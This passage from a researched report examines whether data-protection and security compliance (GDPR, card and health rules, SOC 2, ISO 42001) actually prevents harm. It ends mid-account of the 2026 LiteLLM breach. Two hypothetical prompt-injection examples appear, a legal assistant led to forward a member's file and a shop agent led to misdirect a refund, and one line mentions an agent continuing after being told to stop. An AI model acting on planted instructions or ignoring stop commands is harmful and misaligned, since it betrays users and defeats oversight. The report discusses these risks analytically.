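The Garante sent them because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a rule that gives one authority responsibility for processing that crosses borders, usually the authority in the country where a company has its main European office. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish authority formally recognised its Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante reasoned that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, but that the Irish authority was responsible for any that were continuing.

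The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the entire decision, including the order for a new six-month publicity campaign. The judge held that any case still open when a company gains a main European office must move to the authority of the country where that office is, and found no legal basis for treating finished breaches differently. She added that the Garante's approach would require a court to settle the nature of each breach before deciding who had the power to investigate it. Having accepted this argument, she didn't consider the other nine grounds of appeal, so the judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law.

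*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, warns that the Irish authority may have no power over conduct that ended before the Irish office existed, because its power comes from that office. In that case, nobody can punish the conduct. The commentary's example is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, which a dozen European authorities are investigating because it has no EU office. If it opened one a month before the first fine, every pending case would fail. The commentary unfairly accuses the court of erasing the distinction between finished and continuing breaches without examining it, since the judgment spends several paragraphs on the point. But its larger worry seems right, because the judge explained why the Garante had to hand the case over but not what the Irish authority could do with it.

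According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026, and the Garante might still appeal. Regulators have got further without fines. Meta, X and OpenAI all made changes because they faced the prospect of a halted product. After pressure from the Irish authority, Meta delayed training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year, then resumed with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on the model's output. X stopped using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok after the same authority went to court. In Italy, OpenAI had made its main changes more than a year before the fine.

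### What a region buys

Most companies with a chatbot face questions about where the data will be from customers' purchasing departments, and never deal with a regulator. In response, AI providers now offer storage in a chosen region, processing in a chosen region, limits on how long they keep data, and a promise not to train on it. OpenAI markets regional storage alongside its support for GDPR compliance and its security certificates.

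OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) records that the company began offering European storage in February 2025 and added European processing in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, large business customers can now choose among ten storage regions at no extra cost. Only three, Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, also offer "inference residency", which means the model itself runs on chips in the region. Other steps, including extracting the text from an uploaded PDF, may still happen elsewhere. Billing details and logins may also leave the region, and anything the assistant sends to an outside app falls under that app's terms. In the Emirates, regional processing is available with only one model, the older GPT-5.2.

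Anthropic's own service offers far fewer regions. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two options for processing, "us" and "global", and only one for storage, the United States. Keeping processing in the United States costs 10% more on current models. A European buyer who wants European processing has to buy from one of the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models. The two providers can differ this much because a company can meet the GDPR's conditions for sending data abroad with contracts and other safeguards, though a local region is easier to check off on a compliance checklist.

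Those conditions reflect a harm model. In its *Schrems II* judgment of 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States because American intelligence agencies could search Europeans' data and Europeans had no effective way to challenge this in court. When someone's data is stored in her own country, a local judge is more likely to be able to order its release or deletion, and foreign police have a harder time seizing the server. This matters a good deal to an exiled journalist, for example, but it offers less protection when the provider is American. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with the right legal order can demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore advises buyers to ask which jurisdictions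 can reach the infrastructure, as well as where it is.

Regional storage limits who can lawfully access a record, but it doesn't prevent mistakes an assistant makes before the record exists or with its own authorised access. Suppose a German trade union offers its members a legal assistant and stores all the data in Frankfurt. A woman who has just lost her job asks how long she has to challenge the dismissal. German law gives her three weeks, but the assistant tells her three months, and by the time she sees a lawyer it is too late to bring a claim. If the assistant can also send email, a hidden instruction in an attachment could get it to forward her file to her former employer, even though the original stays in Frankfurt.

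Regional storage can also conflict with safety monitoring, as it did with Microsoft's task adherence check. Providers scan conversations for signs of abuse, such as someone assembling instructions for an attack, and they have to store the conversations somewhere to do it. ChatGPT Business customers who choose a region outside the United States get their main storage there, but according to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, a copy of every prompt and response also goes to the United States for a limited time for safety monitoring. A vendor that chose Europe could still truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you store our data in Europe?" The conflict isn't inevitable, since Microsoft stores its abuse-monitoring data in the geography the customer picked.

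Limits on retention create a more acute form of the problem. Under "zero data retention", the provider deletes each prompt and answer after handling the request. This leaves nothing for a thief to steal later or a court to subpoena, but also nothing for a safety team to review. OpenAI concedes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, for example when a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or an agent carries on after someone tells it to stop. In August 2026, it was testing a solution with early customers in which automated systems search for such patterns in records that the customer holds or encrypts, and tell OpenAI only the type of problem. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers to investigate severe risks, though it promises to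 tell them in writing first, which could alert a customer who is misusing the model.

Anthropic began with the opposite policy. In June 2026 it required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, with no exemptions. It dropped the rule after business customers objected, CX Today reported. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is meant to have customers keep the records themselves. Both companies are now trying to preserve the evidence without holding it themselves. This design arose from a conflict between a contract term and a harm model, and if it works, it is better than either full retention or none.

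OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in, whereas individual Italians had to use a form to opt out. This policy prevents a future model from repeating a client's secrets to a stranger, but like the choice of storage region, it doesn't affect whether the current model's answers are correct.

### Apps, websites and servers after 2018

The Italian case involves one product in one country. The best evidence of the GDPR's wider effect on what developers build predates ChatGPT.

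The most pessimistic study is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. Around the time the law took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and in the following quarters the number of new apps fell by half. To put a value on this, they modeled which apps people use and when developers find it worth launching one, then compared markets with and without the GDPR. They estimated that the law cut both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

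The size of that loss depends on whether developers can predict which apps will succeed. Janssen and colleagues plausibly argue that they can't, so halving the number of launches also removes a good share of future hits. If developers could predict success, a new cost would discourage only the apps that would have failed, and users would hardly notice. The comparison over time is weaker. The GDPR reached the whole store at once, leaving no unaffected apps for comparison, so the estimate may include the effects of other changes in the store during those months. The model also counts only what users gained from apps, so the disappearance of a popular torch app counts as a loss even if the app sold its users' locations. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the privacy benefits.

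Other researchers did find benefits, or at least changes in the intended direction. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies they let in, such as advertisers and analytics firms. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU, though much of the drop had faded by the end of the year. Websites were also more likely to drop small firms, which raised the market's concentration by 17%, presumably to Google's benefit. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, found that a company serving online travel sites could no longer observe 12.5% of consumers once the law let them refuse tracking.

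*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) is probably the most useful study for the question of AI. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones, a control group that the app study lacked. The European companies ended up storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing. Because they held less data, each breach should expose fewer people. However, none of these studies counted breach victims, and storing less data doesn't affect how well a chatbot answers.

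### Practice or paperwork

Scholars disagree about whether laws of this kind affect the people who design products or only the compliance office. The sociologist Lauren Edelman made the sceptical case in *Working Law* (2016), using American employment law. In her account, Congress banned discrimination without saying exactly what employers had to do, and employers responded with policies, diversity offices and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from firm to firm as the way to comply. Judges eventually treated their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so the employers' own structures came to define what the law meant in practice. A woman who sues over harassment may then have a weaker case because her employer had a complaint procedure, even if the manager who ran it was the harasser's friend.

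Edelman and her colleagues tested the last step by coding more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. This is strong evidence about courts, but it concerns employment law, which is enforced mostly through private lawsuits.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the argument to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021). In his account, the structures are privacy policies, impact assessments, privacy offices and a trade in compliance software. The software matters because the person who turns a phrase like "data protection by design" into screens and tick boxes is often a vendor's engineer with little legal training. The customer buys the vendor's reading of the law along with the product. Waldman's evidence comes mostly from interviews and observation inside technology companies.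 Engineers and designers told him that they rarely dealt with the privacy staff, and many thought of privacy as notices and encryption.

For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They found the most thorough privacy practices in the United States and Germany, where privacy officers had influence with senior management and a say in product design. In France and Spain, the work more often consisted of filing the right forms. Stricter written rules didn't explain the difference, since the United States had no general privacy statute. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed it to the broad duties and active regulators that American and German companies faced. Because the Federal Trade Commission can punish any "unfair" practice, a company has to anticipate what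 people might object to, and it can't do that by checking a list of existing rules.

Bamberger and Mulligan sought out privacy officers with strong reputations, who are the most likely to run good programmes and to describe them generously. Waldman's engineers had less reason to flatter the privacy office, but they weren't a random sample either, and they may not have known which of their instructions came from it. Both accounts may well be accurate, since a senior privacy officer could be sincere and well funded and still have little effect on the team that builds the product. The cloud data are evidence against the bleakest version of Waldman's view, because a company can't cut its storage by a quarter with paperwork alone.

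OpenAI's month of changes in 2023 fits Bamberger and Mulligan well, because a regulator with broad powers acted unexpectedly and a product changed. The results fit Waldman better, since so many of the changes were notices, forms and self-declarations, and one of the costliest failings was the lack of a dated document. If Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation is right, the Rome judgment matters beyond a single fine. A foreign AI company used to face any of some thirty European authorities until it opened an office, and a case already under way remained a risk after that. Now it can open the office late and deal mainly with one authority, which is easier to satisfy with a checklist because the company's lawyers can learn its habits.

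## Payment card and health data rules: whether compliance prevents breaches

None of the GDPR studies counted breach victims, so they don't show whether following a data law keeps data safe. The rules for payment cards and American health records are a better test, because both are about twenty years old and researchers have compared organisations that follow them with organisations that don't. These rules also matter to AI vendors, who usually have to meet one set or the other before anyone will buy an assistant that takes card payments or handles a clinic's patient records.

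### What the rules require

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard that binds shops through their contracts with banks. Visa led work on the first version in 2004, and two years later joined American Express, Discover, JCB and Mastercard in founding a council to run the standard. Its twelve requirements cover common security measures such as firewalls, encryption, antivirus software, limits on who can see card data, and regular testing. They are designed to stop a thief who breaks into a shop's systems, copies the card numbers, and sells or uses them. For example, a shop may not keep a card's security code once the bank has approved the payment, because after that the code is useful mainly to a thief.

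The HIPAA Security Rule, which most organisations have had to follow since 2005, covers protected health information in electronic form. It requires each organisation to assess the risks to its own records, which is close to a legal order to write a harm model. It then lists safeguards. Some are mandatory and others are "addressable", meaning that an organisation can use an alternative, or do without, if it documents why that is reasonable. Encryption is addressable. (In January 2025 the US health department proposed making it compulsory, with few exceptions.)

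*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) explains that shops face different levels of scrutiny depending on their size. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) compares the penalties.

| | Card standard | HIPAA Security Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Contract with a bank | Federal regulation |
| Who checks | An outside assessor for shops with over 6 million card payments a year, and for some with over 1 million; otherwise a self-assessment and a quarterly remote scan | The health department's Office for Civil Rights, often after a complaint or a breach |
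| Cost of failure | Reportedly $5,000 to $100,000 a month; possible loss of the right to take cards | $141 to $71,162 per violation, up to about $2.1 million a year for each type |

The card brands enforce the standard, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Security Standards*, but the shop's own bank monitors the shop. Park and Hastings point out that a strict bank risks losing a paying customer. Even the highest reported fines, kept up for a year, would cost a company of Meta's size less than a thousandth of one percent of its revenue. HIPAA's penalties are larger but rare. The Office for Civil Rights imposed 22 in 2022 and 13 in 2023, among an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations. The insurer Anthem paid its largest settlement, $16 million, over a breach discovered in 2015. That came to about 20 cents for each of the nearly 79 million people whose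 data the thieves took.

Full compliance with the card standard is uncommon. Park and Hastings cite industry figures of 43.4% of organisations in 2020, 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023, and attribute the last drop to preparations for a new version. They argue that tougher enforcement helps other regimes do better, and they give HIPAA a success rate of 92%, which they calculated from penalties rather than from measured compliance. They divided the 22 penalties by the number of organisations, multiplied the result by 10,000 and subtracted it from one. If they had multiplied by 100,000, HIPAA would have scored somewhere between 12% and 27%. The same method would give a score of 100% to any regime whose regulator never penalised anyone. The bank's conflict of interest is a good reason to doubt the card standard's enforcement, but the comparison with HIPAA doesn't strengthen that argument.

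### Working through Verizon's figures

The best-known evidence that the card standard prevents breaches comes from Verizon, the American telecoms company. Verizon sells compliance assessments and also investigates breaches, so it had an interest in a favourable result. In 2010 it compared about 200 assessments its staff had carried out in 2008 and 2009 with its investigators' findings at breached companies. Only 22% of the ordinary clients met every requirement when first assessed, and the breached companies were 50% less likely to be compliant than those clients.

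Half of 22% is 11%, and these two figures are enough to estimate how much safer the compliant companies were. Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 220 comply and 780 don't, and suppose that thieves breach 100 of them. If 11% of the breached companies complied, there were 11 breaches among the 220, a risk of 5%. The other 89 breaches fell on the 780, a risk of 11.4%. A compliant company's risk was therefore 0.44 of the others'. The assumed number of breaches makes no difference to the ratio, because it cancels out:

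relative risk = (0.11 / 0.22) / (0.89 / 0.78) ≈ 0.44

The same sum works for single requirements, using the percentages in Network Computing's *Verizon PCI Report* (2010).

| Requirement | Ordinary clients that met it | Breached companies that met it | Implied relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 22% | about 11% | 0.44 |
| Protect stored data | 43% | 19% | 0.31 |
| Track and monitor access | 39% | 15% | 0.28 |
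| Test security regularly | 38% | 19% | 0.38 |

Verizon's data almost certainly overstate how much a company reduces its breach risk by monitoring access to its systems. Taken at face value, they imply that a company that does this has little more than a quarter of the risk of one that doesn't. But a company that reads its logs every day probably also has competent staff, managers who listen to them and a decent budget, and any of these could keep thieves out. The data can't separate the effect of the requirement from the effect of being well run.

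The timing of the judgements is a worse problem. Verizon's assessors examined ordinary clients before anything had gone wrong, whereas its investigators rated the breached companies afterwards, when they knew how the thieves had got in. The standard has several hundred controls, so an investigator can nearly always find one that had lapsed. Vijayan (2015) reported that in a later Verizon review, no breached company had fully complied at the time of the incident. Visa once said the same of every breach it knew of, according to Fast Casual, a restaurant trade publication. Replacing 11% with zero in the formula gives a relative risk of zero, so the standard appears to protect perfectly, but a useless standard could get the same result if investigators looked hard enough for lapses.

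Another method is to count the breached companies that had passed their last assessment before the breach. Digital Transactions, also using Verizon's data, reported that 21% had. That figure gives a relative risk of 0.94, or almost no protection. This version is unfair to the standard, since the 22% describes clients on a first visit, before they had fixed anything, and more of them would presumably have passed in the end. Even so, the estimate moves from strong protection to almost none depending on when someone judged compliance. The result before the breach is the one that matters to a buyer, because it is the only one available when signing a contract.

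Some companies let their security slide after an assessment. Vijayan reported that fewer than a third of the companies in the later Verizon review were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. Prince (2010), in *Verizon*, quoted Wade Baker, Verizon's director of risk intelligence, as saying that companies "suck in their gut for inspection" and relax when it is over. Baker still thought the annual effort worthwhile, because security would erode without it. That seems right, but it also means that a certificate reflects a company's security at its best.

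A 2011 survey avoids the investigators' hindsight. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, asked organisations about their compliance and their breaches. Dark Reading reported that 64% of the compliant organisations said they had suffered no breach of card data in two years, against 38% of the rest, which makes the compliant organisations' risk 0.58 times that of the others. However, the security vendor Imperva paid for the survey, and the same people reported both the compliance and the breaches. Companies with poor monitoring may also not know about all their breaches, which would make the true gap larger.

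Oddly, 88% of the respondents did not agree that compliance reduces breaches. They may have been unable to see a pattern that only shows up across many companies. Or they may have known that the compliant organisations differed in other ways, and so didn't credit the standard for the result.

### Five controls and an insurance policy

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is much shorter than the card standard, and its designers started from actual attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reports in *Cyber Essentials* that investigators examined break-ins at several large organisations and found that capable intruders had used fairly ordinary techniques. One or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user accounts, and protection against malware.

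The designers then wrote down the threat they meant to counter, an attack from the internet using publicly known tools. When outsiders proposed further controls, the designers asked whether each one would make a tangible difference against that threat. They rejected proposals on that basis and kept the original five controls.

The headline figure for the Cyber Essentials scheme is that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. A government speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, presented this as proof that the scheme works. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the science and technology ministry (DSIT) commissioned from the research firm Pye Tait, cites an earlier figure of 80%. That figure, based on claims from 2022, compares organisations with the same insurance policy, so it accounts for differences in cover but not for differences between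 the organisations. Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and found that most thought they would have adopted the controls anyway. The evaluation acknowledges that such organisations may already have been more security-minded.

An 80% or 92% reduction is also suspiciously large next to the 56% that Verizon's figures imply for a far longer list of controls. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because insurance claims are a different outcome from card breaches and Cyber Essentials serves many small firms with simple systems. But it would be surprising if five basic controls produced such a large reduction on their own, especially when most holders certify them through a self-assessment with a 1.1% failure rate.

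Two pieces of evidence suggest that the controls have some effect. DSIT cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, who found that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities they examined, and that none were mitigated without them. Because the evaluation tested the controls directly, its result doesn't depend on which companies choose to certify. The second piece of evidence comes from companies that had less choice. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get the version of the certificate that includes independent testing, and its head of cyber security reported a fall of around 80% in incidents. The figure comes from a promotional brochure and has no comparison group, but it is harder to attribute to only careful firms signing up.

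Organisations with a broader certificate than Cyber Essentials can still lack basic controls. Pye Tait also surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, an international security certificate, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls.

### What happened in hospitals

In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson analyzed data on 243 American hospitals, including each hospital's own assessment of its compliance. Their statistical model allowed compliance and breaches to influence each other, since a hospital may tighten its compliance after a breach. Greater compliance was associated with fewer breaches among hospitals with immature security operations, but it made no measurable difference among those with mature operations.

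We would expect this if checklists mostly supply the basics. A small hospital that has never reviewed who can open patient files will probably find a problem the first time a rule requires it to look. A hospital with a good security team has already done that review, so the rule adds little besides paperwork.

Their later study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), has a stronger design. The US government was paying hospitals to adopt electronic records if they attested to meeting certain standards, which included carrying out a security risk analysis. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that didn't, and compared how breaches changed in each group. Matching accounts for at least some of the differences between well-run and badly run hospitals that undermine Verizon's comparison.

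Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose in the short term and fell later. Attestation had no detectable link with malicious breaches by insiders. The early rise in accidents may only mean that staff had learned to notice and report them. If so, a single year's figures would have made a useful programme look harmful. The result for malicious insiders is less surprising, because a nurse who looks up a celebrity's file may already have permission to open it.

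Kwon and Johnson also found, in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), that hospitals that invested in security before a failure did better than those that waited for one, but that outside pressure weakened the benefit. A hospital that buys encryption because a rule requires it may put less thought into using it well than one that buys it because it is worried about stolen laptops.

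### A faulty shop with a certificate

Rahaman and colleagues tested the services that inspect online shops for security flaws. They built a working shop and planted 35 flaws in it. A remote scan could detect 29 of these, and the scanning rules required a shop to fix 26 of the 29 to pass. The researchers then hired six commercial scanning services, four of which the card council had approved. After each scan they fixed only what the service required, and they repeated the process until the shop passed.

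All six services certified it.

| Scanning service | Price | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

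(Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's system, so its customers got the same results for a sixth of the price.)

Some of these failures were technical. None of the services found either of the planted SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker type database commands into a login form. Such flaws are hard to find from outside, but SQL injection was common, accounting for 24% of the card-data attacks in Verizon's 2010 report. The standard covers this attack, so a shop owner could reasonably believe that a passing scan had ruled it out.

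Other failures are harder to excuse. Every scanning service noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two made the researchers close it, even though the scanning rules require an automatic fail. Rahaman and colleagues don't explain the leniency, but a shop that fails can switch to another scanner.

The remaining six flaws concerned how the shop stored data, including card numbers and security codes kept in plain text. Remote scans cannot detect these flaws. For most shops, the only check on how they store the records a card thief would most want is a questionnaire that the owner fills in.

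The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. The scan covered only 17 of the flaws. Because banks require an official scan, the researchers assumed that most sites had passed one. The most common disqualifying flaw, on 63% of sites, was failing to check whether someone had tampered with code loaded from another company's server. A thief can exploit that to copy card numbers as customers type them, but it takes some work. Fewer sites had an immediately dangerous fault, though 14% could send sensitive information without encryption.

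### Flaws in the standard

Even a perfect inspection would not correct flaws in the standard itself. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues examined what could still go wrong if an organisation followed a standard to the letter. With funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, they went line by line through the 2016 card standard, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax records, and a security standard for the electric grid. They recorded 148 concerns, 46 of them in the card standard, and rated eight of those 46 as high risk.

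Several of the problems matter only if people read the list literally. The standard requires companies to fix weaknesses found in a test break-in but sets no deadline, and one assessor told the researchers that companies often wait until a month or so before the next inspection. The standard protects card numbers but not the email addresses and birth dates that a thief could use to reset an employee's password. In two places, assessors must make extra checks only if a company has installed a certain safeguard, which gives companies a small incentive not to install it.

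The researchers asked an expert from a member organisation of the card council to review 20 of the 46 concerns. He confirmed 18 and called the other two plausible. His agreement is more persuasive because he had some reason to defend the standard. But he was one person, and the count reflects the researchers' own judgement about what is risky. The researchers didn't measure whether thieves had used any of the gaps. The finding most relevant to checklists is that all four experts in the study, across the three standards, had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, whatever their writers intended.

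*Compliant, Yet Breached* (Chandola, 2017) describes a company that followed the letter of the card standard by putting its terminals behind locks and cameras, but whose finance department had refused to pay for good ones. The locks opened easily, the cameras recorded only darkness, and someone tampered with the terminals.

### Target

Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant in September 2013. In November, thieves broke into its systems and took the details of 40 million cards. A staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), reconstructed the attack from public sources. The thieves began with a login stolen from a small heating and refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network for billing and project work. From there they reached the tills and installed software that copied card details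 as customers paid. Target apparently failed to act on several alarms from its security software.

Stevens and colleagues identified a gap that fits this attack well. The version of the standard they studied applied its safeguards only to the part of a network that holds card data. A company could therefore pass with no security at all in the rest of its network, which would give an intruder somewhere to start. (The working group on version 4 told the researchers that it had already changed the passage.)

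The list partly covered what went wrong, since it required companies to monitor access and respond to alerts. Perhaps the auditors missed a weakness in September, or Target met the requirement on the day and lapsed afterwards, or it had the right equipment and procedures and its staff made a bad decision. Defenders of the standard tend to prefer the explanation that Target lapsed, because then neither the list nor the auditors were at fault. The supermarket chain Hannaford had a similar breach five years earlier. It disclosed the theft of more than 4 million card numbers after passing its latest audit, as Digital Transactions reported.

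### A checklist for surgeons

Breaches are hard to count because companies may not notice or report them. Deaths after surgery are much easier to count, and researchers have studied a surgical checklist in large numbers of patients. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which a team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Each item guards against a known way of harming the patient. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks that antibiotics were given on time, and counts the sponges.

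Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. They compared 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards, and deaths fell by nearly half. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied a whole province's adoption of such checklists after the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly on their use. They examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital began using a checklist with the three months after.

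| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2014 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The margin of error for deaths excludes anything close to the earlier result, but it includes a fall of about a fifth, so a modest benefit remains possible.

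Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety research, thought the most likely explanation was that many Ontario teams hadn't really used the checklist. The hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but a nurse can tick 19 boxes without anyone stopping to talk. In the eight-hospital study, local teams trained the staff and observers watched what they did. Even there, the share of patients who received all six of the safety measures tracked rose only from 34% to 57%. Those hospitals improved substantially with an observed rate of 57%, while the Ontario hospitals barely improved with a reported rate near 100%, so the lower rate may well reflect better performance.

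There are also less favorable explanations for the gap. The 2009 study of eight hospitals had no comparison group, and staff knew that researchers were watching, so it may have exaggerated the benefit. Ontario also had less room to improve. In the 2009 study, the death rate fell most clearly at the four hospitals in poorer settings, from 2.1% to 1.0%, while the drop at the four richer ones was small enough to be chance. Similarly, Kwon and Johnson found that compliance made a difference mainly at hospitals where security had been weak.

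Ontario is the closer parallel for an AI vendor filling in a customer's questionnaire, because the authority asked for a completed list and got one. Researchers could later count the deaths in Ontario, but the card industry has no equivalent public count of breaches among certified and uncertified companies. The card brands and banks probably hold most of the records needed to produce one.

### What a buyer can infer from a pass

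Baseline controls probably do reduce common attacks. The Verizon, Ponemon and insurance figures may partly reflect careful companies complying more, but the matched hospital study and the tests of Cyber Essentials answer some of that objection. Attackers also got in through default passwords in about a fifth of the card attacks Verizon studied, so changing those passwords should prevent some attacks. The size of the benefit is unknown, but it is likely to be largest for young companies that have never had a security team, including many AI start-ups.

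Passing a compliance check is much weaker evidence of protection against attacks that aren't on the list. Suppose a furniture shop meets all twelve card requirements and then adds an AI agent that can issue refunds. A customer's email contains a hidden instruction to send the refund for a £900 sofa to someone else's card. Encrypted card data and up-to-date software don't stop this, because the agent is using permissions it is supposed to have. The requirement to limit access might help if someone at the shop thought to cap the agent's refunds. The logs would mainly help the shop work out afterwards where the money went.

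## Audits and certificates: the LiteLLM breach and New York's hiring-tool law

Buyers of business software usually ask for a SOC 2 report even when the vendor handles no payment cards or patient files. The report is often the main proof of security an AI start-up can offer a large customer. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and a licensed accounting firm examines the vendor and writes the report.

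### What a SOC 2 report covers

The examination can cover controls in five areas, which the technology news site TechInformed lists as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The vendor decides which of the other four to include and which of its systems the report covers. It also designs its own controls, because the AICPA's criteria are broad. A vendor could meet the criterion on supplier risk, for example, by collecting each supplier's own SOC 2 report once a year or by having engineers inspect the suppliers' code. The auditor judges whether the vendor's choice satisfies the criterion, then checks that the vendor does what it described.

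A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose a vendor promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor would read the procedure and check that someone had put it in place. For a Type II report, the auditor would pick perhaps 25 people who left during the period and compare each person's last day with the day the account closed. If two accounts stayed open for a month, the report should list them as exceptions, though the overall opinion might still be favourable.

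In a SOC 2 audit, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The AICPA requires auditors to be independent, which stops them from auditing controls they run themselves, but they can still worry about losing a client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories usually hired their own pollution auditors, suggests how much this matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully than those the factories had hired themselves, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

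A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion about certain controls in the past, though vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". It isn't a prediction that nobody will break in, and it doesn't cover whether an AI product gives good answers. The closest area is "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, but a vendor can leave it out. The trade union's legal assistant that got the dismissal deadline wrong could have run on a system in which the auditor found no problems.

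### A management standard for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies published in December 2023, is specifically about AI. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, set objectives, measure its progress and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and information for users. The organisation decides which it needs and must justify leaving any out. An outside body then audits the management system and issues a certificate.

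The standard sets no limits on a model's behaviour, such as a maximum error rate, a list of forbidden answers or a test the model has to pass. Two companies could have chatbots that answer questions about medicines, one recommending a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers and the other once in 100. Both companies could hold the certificate if each had assessed the risk, judged it acceptable by its own criteria and followed its procedures. A good auditor would presumably question the second company's criteria, but could not cite a numerical limit in the standard that the company had exceeded.

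ISO/IEC 42001 is still closer to a harm model than SOC 2 is, because it requires an assessment of how an AI system affects people. A buyer would learn more from that assessment than from the certificate.

### The LiteLLM breach

LiteLLM is an open-source "AI gateway", a program that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. In March 2026, attackers added password-stealing code to two of its releases.

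The attackers got in through Trivy, a free security tool that scans software for known flaws. TechInformed reported that on 19 March someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of it. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of building its releases. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, say they believe the build system was not set to use a specific version of Trivy, so it ran a malicious copy. They believe this copy could read the keys for publishing LiteLLM because every step of the build shared one environment, where the keys were stored permanently.

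On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the keys to publish version 1.82.7 on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Version 1.82.8 soon followed. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched a computer for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets, and sent them to a web address made to look like the company's own. In version 1.82.8, the code ran every time Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. The research firm FutureSearch noticed the malicious code because a bug in it made computers crash. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

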